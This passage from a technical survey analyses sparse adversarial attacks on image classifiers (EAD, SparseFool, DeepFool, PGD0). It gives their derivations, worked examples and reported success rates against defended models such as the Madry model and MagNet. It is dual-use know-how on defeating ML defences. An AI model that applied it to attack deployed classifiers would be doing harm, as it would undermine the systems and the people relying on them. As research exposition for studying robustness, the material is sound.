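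The momentum factor is 0 in the first iteration, so y equals x′. In the second iteration, if the gradient of the loss term stays at −0.80, the distance term adds 2 × 0.007 and makes the total gradient −0.786. Pixel A moves to 0.51486 and then back to 0.51386. The momentum factor is now 1/4, so y becomes about 0.5156. Pixel B again starts from 0.2 and returns there, and will keep doing so until its gradient exceeds 0.1 in size.

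### A threshold without the step size

That limit of 0.1 is a hundred times β, although the objective implies that a gradient larger than β = 0.001 should be enough to change a pixel. The discrepancy comes from the threshold. To minimize a smooth function plus λ‖δ‖₁, ISTA solves a small problem for each feature after the gradient step:

$$\min_u \; \frac{(u-z)^2}{2\alpha} + \lambda|u - x|.$$

If the solution lies above x, setting the derivative to zero gives (u − z)/α + λ = 0, so u = z − αλ. If it lies below x, u = z + αλ. If z is within αλ of x, neither case applies and the solution is x itself. The correct threshold is therefore αλ, as in Beck and Teboulle's derivation. EAD uses β instead, regardless of the step size. Setting αλ = β gives the L1 weight that its iterations actually apply:

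$$\lambda = \frac{\beta}{\alpha}.$$

With β = 0.001 and α = 0.01, the effective weight is 0.1. Chen and colleagues' proof that their iteration is optimal omits α from the quadratic term, so the difference went unnoticed. With the correct threshold of 0.00001, pixel B would have moved to 0.19941.

The weight also grows during the run, because EAD reduces the step size. Torchattacks, a public library of attacks, sets the step size α to 0.01 times the square root of the fraction of iterations that remain. In a run of 1,000 iterations, the effective L1 weight is then 0.1 at the start, 0.2 after 750 iterations and 1 after 990, so EAD does not minimize a single fixed objective. Towards the end, gradient steps become tiny, while soft thresholding still shrinks every change by 0.001 in each iteration. Unless a pixel's gradient is very large, its change shrinks towards zero, and the image may return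 to its original class. EAD keeps the adversarial examples it found earlier, so this wastes iterations but does not ruin the result.

The published averages fit the larger weight much better. On ImageNet, Carlini–Wagner L2 examples have an average L1 norm of 232.2 and an L2 norm of 0.705, while the corresponding figures for EAD are 69.47 and 1.563. With the nominal weight of 0.001, the distance terms come to about 0.7 for Carlini–Wagner and 2.5 for EAD, so EAD would be doing much worse at its own task. With a weight of 0.1, they come to about 24 and 9. (Squaring an average is only an approximation, but the differences are large.)

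The missing step size also makes the tanh comparison less fair than it looks. The tanh version applied β as written, so its run at β = 0.01 should be compared with EAD at β = 0.0001, where the effective weight also starts at 0.01. At that setting, EAD's L1 distortion was 20.98 on MNIST and 10.40 on CIFAR-10, which is 6% and 10% below the tanh version. When both use β = 0.01, the gaps are 39% and 30%. Soft thresholding does seem better, but most of the tanh version's apparent failure probably comes from its much smaller L1 weight.

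### Choosing c and the final example

Each attack tries nine values of c, starting at 0.001, and runs 1,000 iterations for each. Torchattacks multiplies c by ten after each failure until the attack first succeeds, then repeatedly tries the midpoint between the largest c that failed and the smallest that worked.

EAD tests every candidate x′ during optimization and chooses among the successful ones by one of two rules. The elastic-net (EN) rule takes the one with the smallest $\beta\|\delta\|_1 + \|\delta\|_2^2$, and the L1 rule takes the one with the smallest L1 norm. The EN rule uses β rather than β/α, so at β = 0.001 it selects mainly by L2 distance. For the average CIFAR-10 example under this rule, the L1 term contributes about 0.008 and the L2 term about 0.25.

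Nine searches require 9,000 gradients per image. Torchattacks computes the gradient at y but tests for success at x′, so each iteration takes two forward passes and one backward pass, or up to 27,000 passes in total. IBM's *EAD Attack*, the original code release, recommends a single search with a large fixed c when speed matters. This saves eight ninths of the work but skips the search for a small c, which keeps the distortion low.

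### Distortion on three datasets

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 correctly classified images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 100 from ImageNet, where the network was Inception v3. The table gives averages for randomly chosen target classes, with β = 0.001. All three attacks succeeded on every image.

| Dataset | Attack | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Carlini–Wagner L2 | 22.46 | 1.972 | 0.514 |
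| | EAD, EN rule | 17.40 | 2.001 | 0.594 |
| | EAD, L1 rule | 14.11 | 2.211 | 0.768 |
| CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner L2 | 13.62 | 0.392 | 0.044 |
| | EAD, EN rule | 8.18 | 0.502 | 0.097 |
| | EAD, L1 rule | 6.07 | 0.613 | 0.170 |
| ImageNet | Carlini–Wagner L2 | 232.2 | 0.705 | 0.030 |
| | EAD, EN rule | 69.47 | 1.563 | 0.238 |
| | EAD, L1 rule | 40.9 | 1.598 | 0.293 |

With the L1 rule, EAD reduced the L1 distortion by 37% on MNIST, 55% on CIFAR-10 and 82% on ImageNet. The L2 and L∞ norms rose because the attack changed fewer pixels by larger amounts. On ImageNet, the L∞ norm, which measures the largest single change, grew about tenfold, and the L2 norm more than doubled.

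The two earlier L1 attacks in the comparison were weak. Both are versions of the fast gradient method, one with a single step and one with ten. They divide the gradient by its L1 norm, then move every pixel in proportion to its gradient. The norm affects only the length of the step, so it doesn't make the perturbation sparse. The single-step attack succeeded on only 39% of the MNIST images and 1% of the ImageNet images. The iterative attack succeeded on every MNIST image, but its average L1 distortion was 32.94, higher than that of the L2 version. On ImageNet it succeeded on 77% of the images, with an average L1 distortion of 526.4.

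Increasing β doesn't always reduce the L1 norm. On CIFAR-10 with the L1 rule, the average norm fell to 5.15 at β = 0.005 but rose to 6.57 at β = 0.05. Chen and colleagues attribute the rise to excessive shrinking.

### Transfer to a distilled network

EAD's examples also transferred well, meaning that images made to fool one network often fooled another. Chen and colleagues built examples against an undefended MNIST network and tested them on a defensively distilled one. Few examples from any method transferred at κ = 0, but more did at higher κ, which requires a larger lead for the target's logit. EAD reached nearly 99% success at κ = 50, whereas the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack peaked at about 88%, at κ = 40. For the hardest target class of each image, EAD's best rate was 87% and the Carlini–Wagner attack's was 30.5%.

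Adding adversarial examples to the training data gave less impressive results. After training on EAD examples, the average L1 norm of EAD's perturbations on MNIST rose from 14.11 to 17.04, but the attack still succeeded every time. Training on EAD and Carlini–Wagner examples together gave 16.83, no better than EAD examples alone.

### The Madry model

A more ambitious test targeted an MNIST network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that became known as the Madry model, after the paper's first author. Its developers trained it on adversarial examples in which projected gradient descent could change each pixel by up to 0.3. They then invited outsiders to attack it in a public contest, the *mnist challenge*, which kept the network's weights secret and imposed the same per-pixel limit.

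Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, dropped that limit. They built examples against three undefended networks at once and tested how many also fooled the Madry model. The table shows untargeted results for 1,000 images, with β = 0.01 for EAD.

| Attack | Success | L1 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2, κ = 10 | 4.9% | 23.2 | 0.42 |
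| EAD, κ = 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 0.80 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, κ = 30 | 71.3% | 51.0 | 0.76 |
| EAD, κ = 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 0.97 |
| Projected gradient descent, limit 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 0.80 |

With random targets, EAD reached 98.5% at κ = 50, compared with 92.9% for Carlini–Wagner. EAD's perturbations had lower L1 and L2 norms in that test, so its advantage did not come merely from larger perturbations.

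One objection is that the Madry model was never meant to withstand such changes. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) points out that the model was claimed to be robust on MNIST only to changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, while EAD's successful examples contain changes of 0.8 to 1 on average. The model's developers had reported that accuracy drops sharply just beyond 0.3. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) judged each defence only within the limits it claimed, because exceeding those limits often makes an attack easy. They accepted the claims for the Madry model's kind of training, and cited Sharma and Chen as evidence that training on L∞ examples alone gives limited robustness under other norms.

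Sharma and Chen acknowledged that the model had been trained only for a limit of 0.3 and tried retraining it with higher limits. At 0.4 and above, accuracy fell to about 11%, roughly the level of guessing. This is unavoidable at 0.5 or more, because an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

Their argument against the contest's rule is stronger than their claim against the model. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an L1 norm of 235 and plainly visible noise, yet the rule allows it. EAD's examples at κ = 30 have an L1 norm of only 34 but break the rule. *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics* (2018) also reports that EAD completely defeats the Madry model, and the same objection applies to that claim.

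### MagNet

MagNet is a defence built from autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. A detector rejects images that the autoencoder reconstructs badly or that the classifier labels very differently after reconstruction. Accepted images go through an autoencoder again before classification, a step meant to remove small perturbations. Carlini and Wagner had already defeated the defence in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) by training their own copy of it and attacking the copy. This approach requires knowing that the defence is in place.

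Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, assumed an attacker who doesn't know about the defence, the setting in which MagNet had performed well. They built examples against the unprotected classifier and then passed them through MagNet. About 90% of EAD's examples on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10 got past it, compared with 10% and 52% for the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. With the EN rule on MNIST, increasing the L1 weight β from 0.001 to 0.1 raised EAD's best success rate from 46% to 90%.

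Strengthening the defence with larger autoencoders and two extra detectors cut EAD's best success rate on MNIST to 66%. On CIFAR-10, larger autoencoders improved the defence against the Carlini–Wagner attack but raised EAD's best success rate from 80% to 94%.

Two problems weaken these results. Lu and colleagues couldn't reproduce MagNet's published performance and attacked versions they trained themselves, which may have been weaker than the original. Their distortion figures for MNIST also contain an error. For most EAD settings the average L1 norm is below the average L2 norm (0.266 and 2.730 in one case), which is impossible because a perturbation's L1 norm is never smaller than its L2 norm. The success rates may still be right, but readers can't tell from these figures how small the perturbations were.

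### Small L1 norm, many changed pixels

Chen and colleagues did not report how many pixels EAD changes, but their averages allow a rough lower bound. For any perturbation, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\|\delta\|_0 \ge \left(\frac{\|\delta\|_1}{\|\delta\|_2}\right)^2,$$

with equality only when all nonzero changes have the same size. Real perturbations mix large and small changes, so the true counts are probably well above the bounds below. The last column converts the mean pixel counts of the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack for random targets into the largest number of features they could involve.

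| Dataset | Carlini–Wagner L2, at least | EAD with L1 rule, at least | Carlini–Wagner L0, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 130 | 41 | 16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,207 | 98 | 39 |
| ImageNet | 108,000 | 655 | 1,230 |

EAD's perturbations may be far sparser than the L2 attack's, but on MNIST and CIFAR-10 they still change at least two and a half times as many features as the L0 attack's. The ImageNet bounds don't show whether EAD or the L0 attack changes fewer features.

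Part of the reason is that the L1 penalty tends to concentrate changes on the features with the largest gradients, even if they have little room to move, as in the three-feature example of the first section. The squared L2 term encourages spreading the changes over more features. Suppose eight pixels have equal gradients, and the attack can either change one of them by 0.8 or all eight by 0.1. On a linear model, both options lower the margin equally, and both have an L1 norm of 0.8. The squared L2 norm is 0.64 for the single change and 0.08 for the eight small ones, so EAD's objective is lower when all eight pixels change.

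## SparseFool: replacing the decision boundary with a plane (2018–2019)

EAD can compute 9,000 gradients for one image because it searches for a sparse perturbation in small steps, each of which requires a pass through the whole network. SparseFool (Modas et al., 2018) replaces the boundary between two classes with a plane, so the L1 problem has an exact solution that takes little more work than sorting the features. SparseFool finds the plane with DeepFool, an earlier L2 attack.

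### DeepFool

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, start with two classes and a linear margin, $m(x) = w^\top x + b$. The margin is zero on a hyperplane, a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the image space ("plane" for short). The smallest L2 perturbation that reaches it is

$$\delta = -\frac{m(x)}{\|w\|_2^2}\, w.$$

For a neural network, DeepFool computes the margin and its gradient at the current image and takes this step as if the margin were linear. It then repeats the calculation from the new image until the label changes. This is a version of Newton's method for finding a root.

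In an example with two features, the margin is $(x_1-0.8)^2 + (x_2-0.6)^2 - 0.25$, which is negative inside a disc of radius 0.5 around (0.8, 0.6). The image (0, 0) is 0.5 away from the disc. DeepFool's first step has length 0.375, the second brings the total to 0.4875 and the third to 0.4998. The steps approach the boundary without crossing it, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02, which moves the image to about (0.41, 0.31), just inside the disc.

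With more than two classes, DeepFool estimates the distance to each competing class k as $|f_k - f_y| / \|\nabla f_k - \nabla f_y\|_2$ and steps towards the nearest. The result is not guaranteed to be the smallest possible perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image, while an older optimization attack took more than 50 seconds to find perturbations about as small.

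DeepFool also extends to other norms. In the L1 version, each step changes only the feature with the largest gradient, by $|m|/|w_i|$. The resulting perturbation is very sparse, but the step ignores the box constraint, so L1-DeepFool failed on most images after clipping.

### The plane and the L1 problem

SparseFool therefore runs the L2 version of DeepFool and uses the result only to locate the boundary. Let $x_B$ be the point that DeepFool reaches and a its class there. The direction perpendicular to the boundary, called the normal, is approximately

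$$w = \nabla f_a(x_B) - \nabla f_y(x_B).$$

Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, his doctoral thesis, derives this from a first-order Taylor expansion. The logits of a and y are nearly equal at $x_B$, so the constant terms cancel and the boundary becomes the set of points z with $w^\top(z - x_B) = 0$. He stresses that DeepFool linearizes the classifier, whereas SparseFool linearizes the boundary itself. The problem is now

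$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_1 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\top(x+\delta-x_B) = 0, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^d.$$

The solver works on one feature at a time:

1. Choose the unused feature with the largest $|w_i|$.
2. Move it by $|w^\top(x - x_B)|/|w_i|$ in the direction of the sign of $w_i$, which would reach the plane if the feature had enough room.
3. Clip the new value to the valid range.
4. Stop if the image is now on the plane. Otherwise, mark the feature as used and return to step 1.

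This is the greedy solution of a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a container of limited capacity with divisible materials to maximize their total value. The best method is to take the materials in order of value per unit of weight. Here the weight is the L1 change and the value is progress towards the plane. If feature i can move by at most $u_i$ in the useful direction, moving it that far adds $u_i$ of weight and $|w_i|u_i$ of value, so its value per unit of weight is $|w_i|$. The solver finds the smallest capacity, or total L1 change, that allows enough progress to reach the plane.

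No other solution has a smaller L1 norm. Suppose a solution changes feature j although feature i, with $|w_i| > |w_j|$, has not yet reached its limit of 0 or 1. Reducing the change in j by a small amount t and increasing the change in i by $t|w_j|/|w_i|$ keeps the image on the plane. The increase is smaller than t, so the L1 norm falls. An optimal solution must therefore change the features with the largest weights first and move each to 0 or 1 before changing the next, so only the last one can end in between.

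This part of SparseFool was not new. In *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) had already solved linearized attack problems with box constraints in time proportional to d log d, about the time needed to sort d features. The solution is optimal only for L1. In the three-feature example of the first section, the solver would change all three features, although changing one is enough.

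Sometimes no valid image lies on the plane, because DeepFool doesn't enforce the box constraint and $x_B$ may be outside the box. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) handles this case by moving to the corner of the box closest to the plane. SparseFool's pseudocode has no separate rule for this case, but it reaches the same corner by pushing every feature to its limit.

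### Why one pass can miss

In the disc example, the normal is (0.8, 0.6) and the plane is $0.8x_1 + 0.6x_2 = 0.51$. Feature 1 has the larger weight, so the solver moves it to 0.64 and leaves feature 2 at 0. The margin at (0.64, 0) is still 0.14. The plane is accurate near $x_B$, but the solver moved to a part of it outside the disc. No change to feature 1 alone could have worked, since the margin never falls below 0.11 while feature 2 is 0.

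Modas and colleagues expected one pass to be enough but found that it often wasn't. SparseFool therefore repeats the process from each new image, running DeepFool, building a new plane and solving the L1 problem, until the label changes. In the example, the new plane's normal is about (0.26, 0.97), which points mostly along feature 2. The solver moves that feature to 0.13, and the image enters the disc after a total change of 0.77.

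Each pass can change any feature again, but no step checks whether earlier changes are still needed. The Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, by contrast, spends nearly all its time removing changes.

Each pass also moves toward the class that DeepFool finds nearest in L2 distance, which may not be the class that requires the smallest L1 change. For a targeted attack, Modas proposes computing the boundary point for the chosen class in every pass, but he describes this version in one sentence and gives no results for it.

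### Aiming beyond the boundary

SparseFool has one parameter, λ ≥ 1, which Modas calls an "over-shooting parameter". The method replaces $x_B$ with $x + \lambda(x_B - x)$, so a larger λ moves the plane further from the image. With λ = 2 in the disc example, the solver moves feature 1 to its limit of 1 and feature 2 to 0.37. The image enters the disc in one pass instead of two, but the total change is 1.37 instead of 0.77. In a real image, the features with the largest weights soon reach their limits, so reaching a more distant plane requires changing more features.

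Modas and colleagues varied λ from 1 to 6 when attacking an Inception v3 network on 4,000 ImageNet images. The share of images that fooled the network varied between roughly 75% and 100%, the median number of changed pixels between 40 and 120, and the average number of passes between 4 and 14. With λ near 1, the perturbations were sparsest, but the attack failed more often and needed more passes. In their main tests, they used λ = 1 for MNIST and λ = 3 for CIFAR-10.

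### Speed and sparsity

The main comparison tested SparseFool against JSMA and the one-pixel attack, an evolutionary search that uses no gradients, on the 10,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. For each image, Modas and colleagues started the one-pixel attack with a single pixel and allowed more until it succeeded. This attack was so slow that they ran it on only 100 images. Each cell gives the fooling rate (the share of images whose predicted label changes), the median percentage of pixels changed and the average time per image.

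| Network | SparseFool | JSMA | One-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.93% / 1.66% / 0.14 s | 95.73% / 4.85% / 0.66 s | 100% / 9.43% / 310.2 s |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 100% / 1.07% / 0.34 s | 98.12% / 2.25% / 6.28 s | 100% / 0.15% / 102.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 100% / 1.27% / 0.69 s | 100% / 3.91% / 8.73 s | 100% / 0.20% / 167.4 s |

SparseFool changed about 13 pixels on MNIST and 11 to 13 on CIFAR-10, a third to half as many as JSMA. Part of this advantage may come from the choice of target. JSMA targeted a random class, even though any wrong label counted as success, while SparseFool targeted a nearby one. In Carlini and Wagner's experiments, random targets required changing about twice as many pixels as the easiest ones.

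The one-pixel attack did badly on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it needed only one or two pixels, so SparseFool changed far more pixels there than necessary. Modas and colleagues attribute this to solving a linearized L1 problem instead of the L0 problem, and accept the extra pixels in exchange for a speed-up of about 270 times.

Both baselines were too slow for ImageNet, so SparseFool was compared there with random changes that set about as many values in each colour channel to 0 or 255 as SparseFool changed. SparseFool fooled all four networks on all 4,000 images.

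| ImageNet network | Pixels changed (median) | Seconds per image | Fooling rate of random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.18% | 5.09 | 18.2% |
| ResNet-101 | 0.23% | 8.07 | 13.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.29% | 10.07 | 14.5% |
| Inception v3 | 0.14% | 4.94 | 9.6% |

The comparison with random changes shows that the choice of pixels matters, but the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack would have been a stronger baseline. On Inception v3, SparseFool's 0.14% of pixels is 70 to 125 pixels, depending on the image resolution, while the Carlini–Wagner attack's mean is 48. On CIFAR-10, SparseFool's median is about twice the Carlini–Wagner attack's mean for the easiest target. These figures come from different networks and images, and they compare medians with means, but they suggest that SparseFool gave up some sparsity to cut the time per image from minutes to seconds.

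The perturbations were mostly specific to one network. When Modas and colleagues tested them on a different ImageNet network, the perturbations fooled it on 8% to 28% of the images.

### How flat is the boundary?

SparseFool relies on the claim that decision boundaries have low mean curvature near ordinary images. A boundary in d-dimensional space has d − 1 principal curvatures, which measure how strongly it bends in different directions, and the mean curvature is their average.

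Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) report some of the evidence that the boundary is locally flat in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*. For two networks and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found the boundary point nearest each image and computed the principal curvatures there. The large majority were close to zero. The architecture alone doesn't guarantee this flatness, because *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) shows that the boundary can become exponentially more curved with depth in networks with random weights.

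However, a low average curvature can hide a few strongly curved directions. Fawzi and colleagues found such directions using 100 training images and showed that the boundary also curves along them near other images. The networks are most vulnerable in these shared directions. When the researchers projected DeepFool's perturbations onto the 200 most curved ones, the perturbations kept 64% of their length on one network and 60% on the other, compared with 25% for random noise. An attack is therefore more likely than random noise to meet the curved parts of the boundary.

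Newer measurements on CIFAR-10 networks are consistent with this. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) found higher curvature in subspaces built from adversarial directions than in random subspaces. In networks with ordinary training, the mean curvature near images tended to be negative, so the boundary bends away from the image, as the disc does. Where this happens, a plane through the nearest boundary point underestimates how far the attack has to go, which would explain why single passes often fall short and why λ > 1 helps.

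A sparse step also travels much further than the L2 step that located the plane. Suppose the plane is at L2 distance r and all d features have equal weight. To reach the plane by changing only k of them, the attack has to travel

$$r\sqrt{d/k}.$$

For 13 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, or 39 features, this is about nine times r. Real weights are uneven and the solver picks the largest, so the true factor is smaller, but the attack still moves further from the point where it measured the boundary when it changes fewer features.

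An experiment by Modas and colleagues may show this effect. They attacked 100 ImageNet images while limiting how far each value could change, on a scale from 0 to 255. Raising the limit reduced the number of changed pixels at first, but beyond about 25 it made almost no difference. On a flat boundary, a higher limit should have kept reducing the number. Perhaps the larger changes moved the image out of the region where the plane was accurate, and the extra passes then offset the reduction in changed pixels. The result also means that SparseFool can keep its changes fairly faint without changing many more pixels.

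If curvature slows SparseFool down, the attack should run faster on a network with a flatter boundary. Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples, flattens the boundary. Modas and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained this way against L∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. SparseFool still fooled it on every image, and the time per image fell from 0.69 to 0.3 seconds, which they attribute to the plane fitting the boundary better. The median share of changed pixels rose from 1.27% to 2.44% (about 13 to 25 pixels). They call this change slight, although it nearly doubles the number of pixels. In later tests on other robust models, SparseFool often failed.

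## Projected gradient descent onto the L0 set (2019)

EAD and SparseFool minimize the L1 norm, so they don't directly control how many pixels they change. Croce and Hein adapted projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack under L2 and L∞ limits, to change at most k pixels. Their attack, PGD₀, is fast and computes its projection exactly, but it can miss adversarial examples that other attacks find with the same pixel limit, because repeating an exact projection is a poor way to search for the right pixels.

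### Ordinary PGD

PGD repeats two operations. It takes a gradient step that raises the classifier's loss, usually cross-entropy, and then moves the result to the nearest permitted perturbation:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \eta\, s(\nabla L(x+\delta))\big).$$

η is the step size, Π is the projection, and s converts the gradient into a direction suited to the norm. Under an L∞ limit ε, s keeps only the sign of each entry, so every feature moves by η. The projection then clips each change to between −ε and ε. *How many perturbations break this model?* (2022) gives the projection for an L2 limit, which rescales the perturbation to length ε if it is longer. An attacker usually runs PGD from several random starting points, since different starts can lead to different local solutions.

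The projection preserves much of the gradient step's changes under these two limits but undoes most of them under an L0 limit. A gradient step changes nearly every pixel of a CIFAR-10 image, so with a budget of 20 pixels, the projection must restore about 98% of the image's pixels to their original values.

### The gradient step in PGD₀

PGD₀ divides the gradient by its L1 norm before taking the step:

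$$z = \delta + \eta\,\frac{\nabla L(x+\delta)}{\|\nabla L(x+\delta)\|_1}, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \Pi_k(z).$$

The normalization fixes the total size of the proposed changes at η. Without it, steps would become tiny whenever the network is very confident, because the cross-entropy gradient is then close to zero. Normalization rescales the gradient without making it sparser, so only the projection $\Pi_k$ makes the perturbation sparse.

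For adversarial training, Croce and Hein used a seemingly large step size of η = 30,000/255, or about 118. This is an average change of 0.15 per feature on MNIST and 0.04 on CIFAR-10. The features with the largest gradients change far more than the average, probably often by more than the valid range allows, so how the projection treats such changes matters a lot.

### The exact projection

Let $z_i$ be the proposed change to pixel i, with three values for a colour pixel, and let $P(z_i)$ be that change after clipping to the valid range. The projection looks for the permitted perturbation with the smallest squared distance to z. This distance is a sum over pixels, so each pixel contributes separately:

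- If the attack restores pixel i to its original value, the pixel adds $\|z_i\|^2$ to the distance.
- If the attack keeps pixel i, the best permitted value is $P(z_i)$, and the pixel adds $\|z_i - P(z_i)\|^2$.

Keeping a pixel therefore reduces the distance by its gain,

$$\phi_i = \|z_i\|^2 - \|z_i - P(z_i)\|^2.$$

For a set S of kept pixels, the total squared distance is $\sum_i \|z_i\|^2 - \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i$. The first sum is the same for every S, so the projection keeps the k pixels with the largest gains $\phi_i$, clips them and restores the rest to their original values. It can find these pixels by sorting the gains, without searching over all possible sets.

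Ranking pixels by the size of the proposed change can select the wrong ones. Suppose k = 1, and two greyscale pixels have proposed changes of 0.7 and 0.6 but can change by at most 0.1 and 0.9 before leaving the valid range. The ranking would select the first pixel, even though the second can change by more.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed change | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Room | 0.1 | 0.9 |
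| Change after clipping | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Gain | 0.49 − 0.36 = 0.13 | 0.36 − 0 = 0.36 |
| Squared distance if only this pixel is kept | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 | 0.49 + 0 = 0.49 |

Keeping the larger proposal gives a squared distance of 0.72, while the exact projection keeps pixel 2 and gives 0.49.

The step size also affects how PGD₀ ranks pixels. If a greyscale pixel has room $u$ and the proposal overshoots it, the gain is $u(2|z_i| - u)$, which is approximately $2u|z_i|$ for very large proposals. In the first step $z_i$ is proportional to the gradient, so PGD₀ ranks pixels by gradient times room, which is the optimal L0 rule for a linear classifier. When the steps are too small to reach any limit, the gain is $z_i^2$, and PGD₀ ranks pixels by gradient alone.

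### Why the support tends to lock

The projection finds the permitted point nearest to z, whereas the attack's goal is the permitted point with the highest loss. After each step, the projection resets the change to zero at every pixel outside the support. A new pixel can therefore enter the support only if its gain from a single step is larger than the gain a kept pixel has accumulated over many steps.

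The three-feature classifier from the first section shows the effect. Its weights are 4, 3 and 2, the features can decrease by at most 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and the attack must reduce the margin by 1.5. Changing feature 3 alone is enough. Let k = 1 and η = 0.18, so that each step proposes further decreases of 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in step 1 | 0.0064 | 0.0036 | 0.0016 |
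| Gain in step 2 | 0.0220 | 0.0036 | 0.0016 |
| Gain in step 3 and after | 0.0260 | 0.0036 | 0.0016 |

PGD₀ selects feature 1 in the first step, but that feature soon reaches its limit, having reduced the margin by only 0.4. Feature 3 would need 19 steps to change by the necessary 0.75, but the projection resets it to zero after each step, so the attack fails no matter how long it runs. With η = 9, the proposed decreases in the first step are 4, 3 and 2, which give gains of 0.79, 1.16 and 2.79. PGD₀ therefore selects feature 3 and succeeds at once.

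Beck and Eldar (2012), in *Sparsity Constrained Nonlinear Optimization*, give the general condition for such a dead end, for problems without a box constraint and with an ordinary gradient step of size α. A perturbation that uses its full budget stays where it is exactly when the gradient is zero on every changed feature and

$$\alpha\,|g_i| \le \text{the smallest change in the support}$$

for every other feature i. (With a box constraint, a feature at its limit can have a nonzero gradient, like feature 1 in the example.) The condition depends on the step size, which it wouldn't do for a convex set. Smaller steps make more perturbations satisfy it, so the attack can stop in more places.

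Larger steps weaken the lock, but they may move the method away even from the best solution. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) shows that the best solution is a fixed point for every step size below $1/L_b$, where $L_b$ bounds the gradient's rate of change. In PGD₀, a long step can replace many pixels at once, based on a gradient that describes only small changes. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* makes this criticism of all attacks that take a dense gradient step and then make it sparse.

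PGD₀ also has no rule for rejecting a step that lowers the loss. *An Augmented Lagrangian Method for Optimization Problems with Structured Geometric Constraints* (2021) describes a projected gradient method for nonconvex sets that shortens a step until the objective has improved enough compared with recent iterations. Adding this rule to PGD₀ would prevent bad replacements, but the shorter steps would make the support more likely to lock.

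Random restarts help by starting the search from different supports, but a few restarts sample only a tiny share of the possible supports. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, describe PGD₀ as very likely to get trapped in local maxima, and *SegPAR* (2026) attributes PGD₀'s weakness to the nonconvex constraint. To avoid this, Zhong and Liu store the positions and sizes of the changes in separate variables, so that a pixel outside the support can keep its accumulated progress.

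### Hard thresholding and an exact penalty

Hard thresholding sets small changes to zero and leaves larger ones as they are. Without the box constraint, the projection in PGD₀ is a form of hard thresholding in which the budget k determines the cutoff. Another version puts a price λ on each changed feature instead of fixing their number. After a gradient step of size α, it solves

$$\min_u \frac{(u-z_i)^2}{2\alpha} + \lambda\,[u \neq 0],$$

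where the bracket is 1 if u is nonzero and 0 otherwise. Keeping $z_i$ costs λ and removing it costs $z_i^2/(2\alpha)$, so the method keeps changes larger than $\sqrt{2\alpha\lambda}$. With a box constraint, it keeps those whose gain $\phi_i$ exceeds 2αλ.

Features do not compete for k places in this version, but changes below the cutoff cannot accumulate across steps. If the cutoff is 0.2 and each gradient step changes a feature by 0.15, the method resets the change to zero every time, although two steps together would exceed the cutoff.

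Kanzow and Weiß (2025), in *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems*, tested this method against one that lets changes grow gradually. They give each feature an auxiliary variable $y_i \ge 0$ and add a term such as $y_i(y_i - 2)$ to the objective. The term is lowest at $y_i = 1$, where it equals −1, and rises to 0 at $y_i = 0$. If $\delta_i y_i$ must be zero, an unchanged feature can have $y_i = 1$, but a changed feature must have $y_i = 0$, which makes its term 1 higher. These increases add up to the L0 count.

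The method then replaces the strict requirement with a penalty, $a|\delta_i|y_i$. For a given change, choosing the best $y_i$ makes the cost of changing feature i

$$2t - t^2, \quad t = \tfrac{1}{2}a|\delta_i|,$$

until t reaches 1, after which the cost stays at 1. The cost therefore rises continuously from 0 to 1 instead of jumping, and a feature can build up its change over several steps. The method increases a until every product $|\delta_i|y_i$ is nearly zero. Kanzow and Weiß prove that under suitable conditions a finite penalty is enough for the solutions of the original problem to remain solutions of the penalized one, which is why they call the penalty exact.

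The experiments used one network and the first 100 MNIST training images. For each image, the weight on the classification term was gradually increased until the label changed. Hard thresholding changed about 17 pixels on average. The penalty method changed about 11 with the spectral gradient method, a projected-gradient solver, but about 29 with a proximal solver. Hard thresholding was clearly the fastest.

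The choice of solver thus mattered more than the choice between hard thresholding and the penalty. The test is too small to rank attacks, since it covers 100 images and one network and includes neither PGD₀ nor any other established sparse attack. Its classification term may have increased all the counts, because it rewards raising the probabilities of all nine wrong digits when an untargeted attack needs to raise only one.

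### Results at fixed pixel budgets

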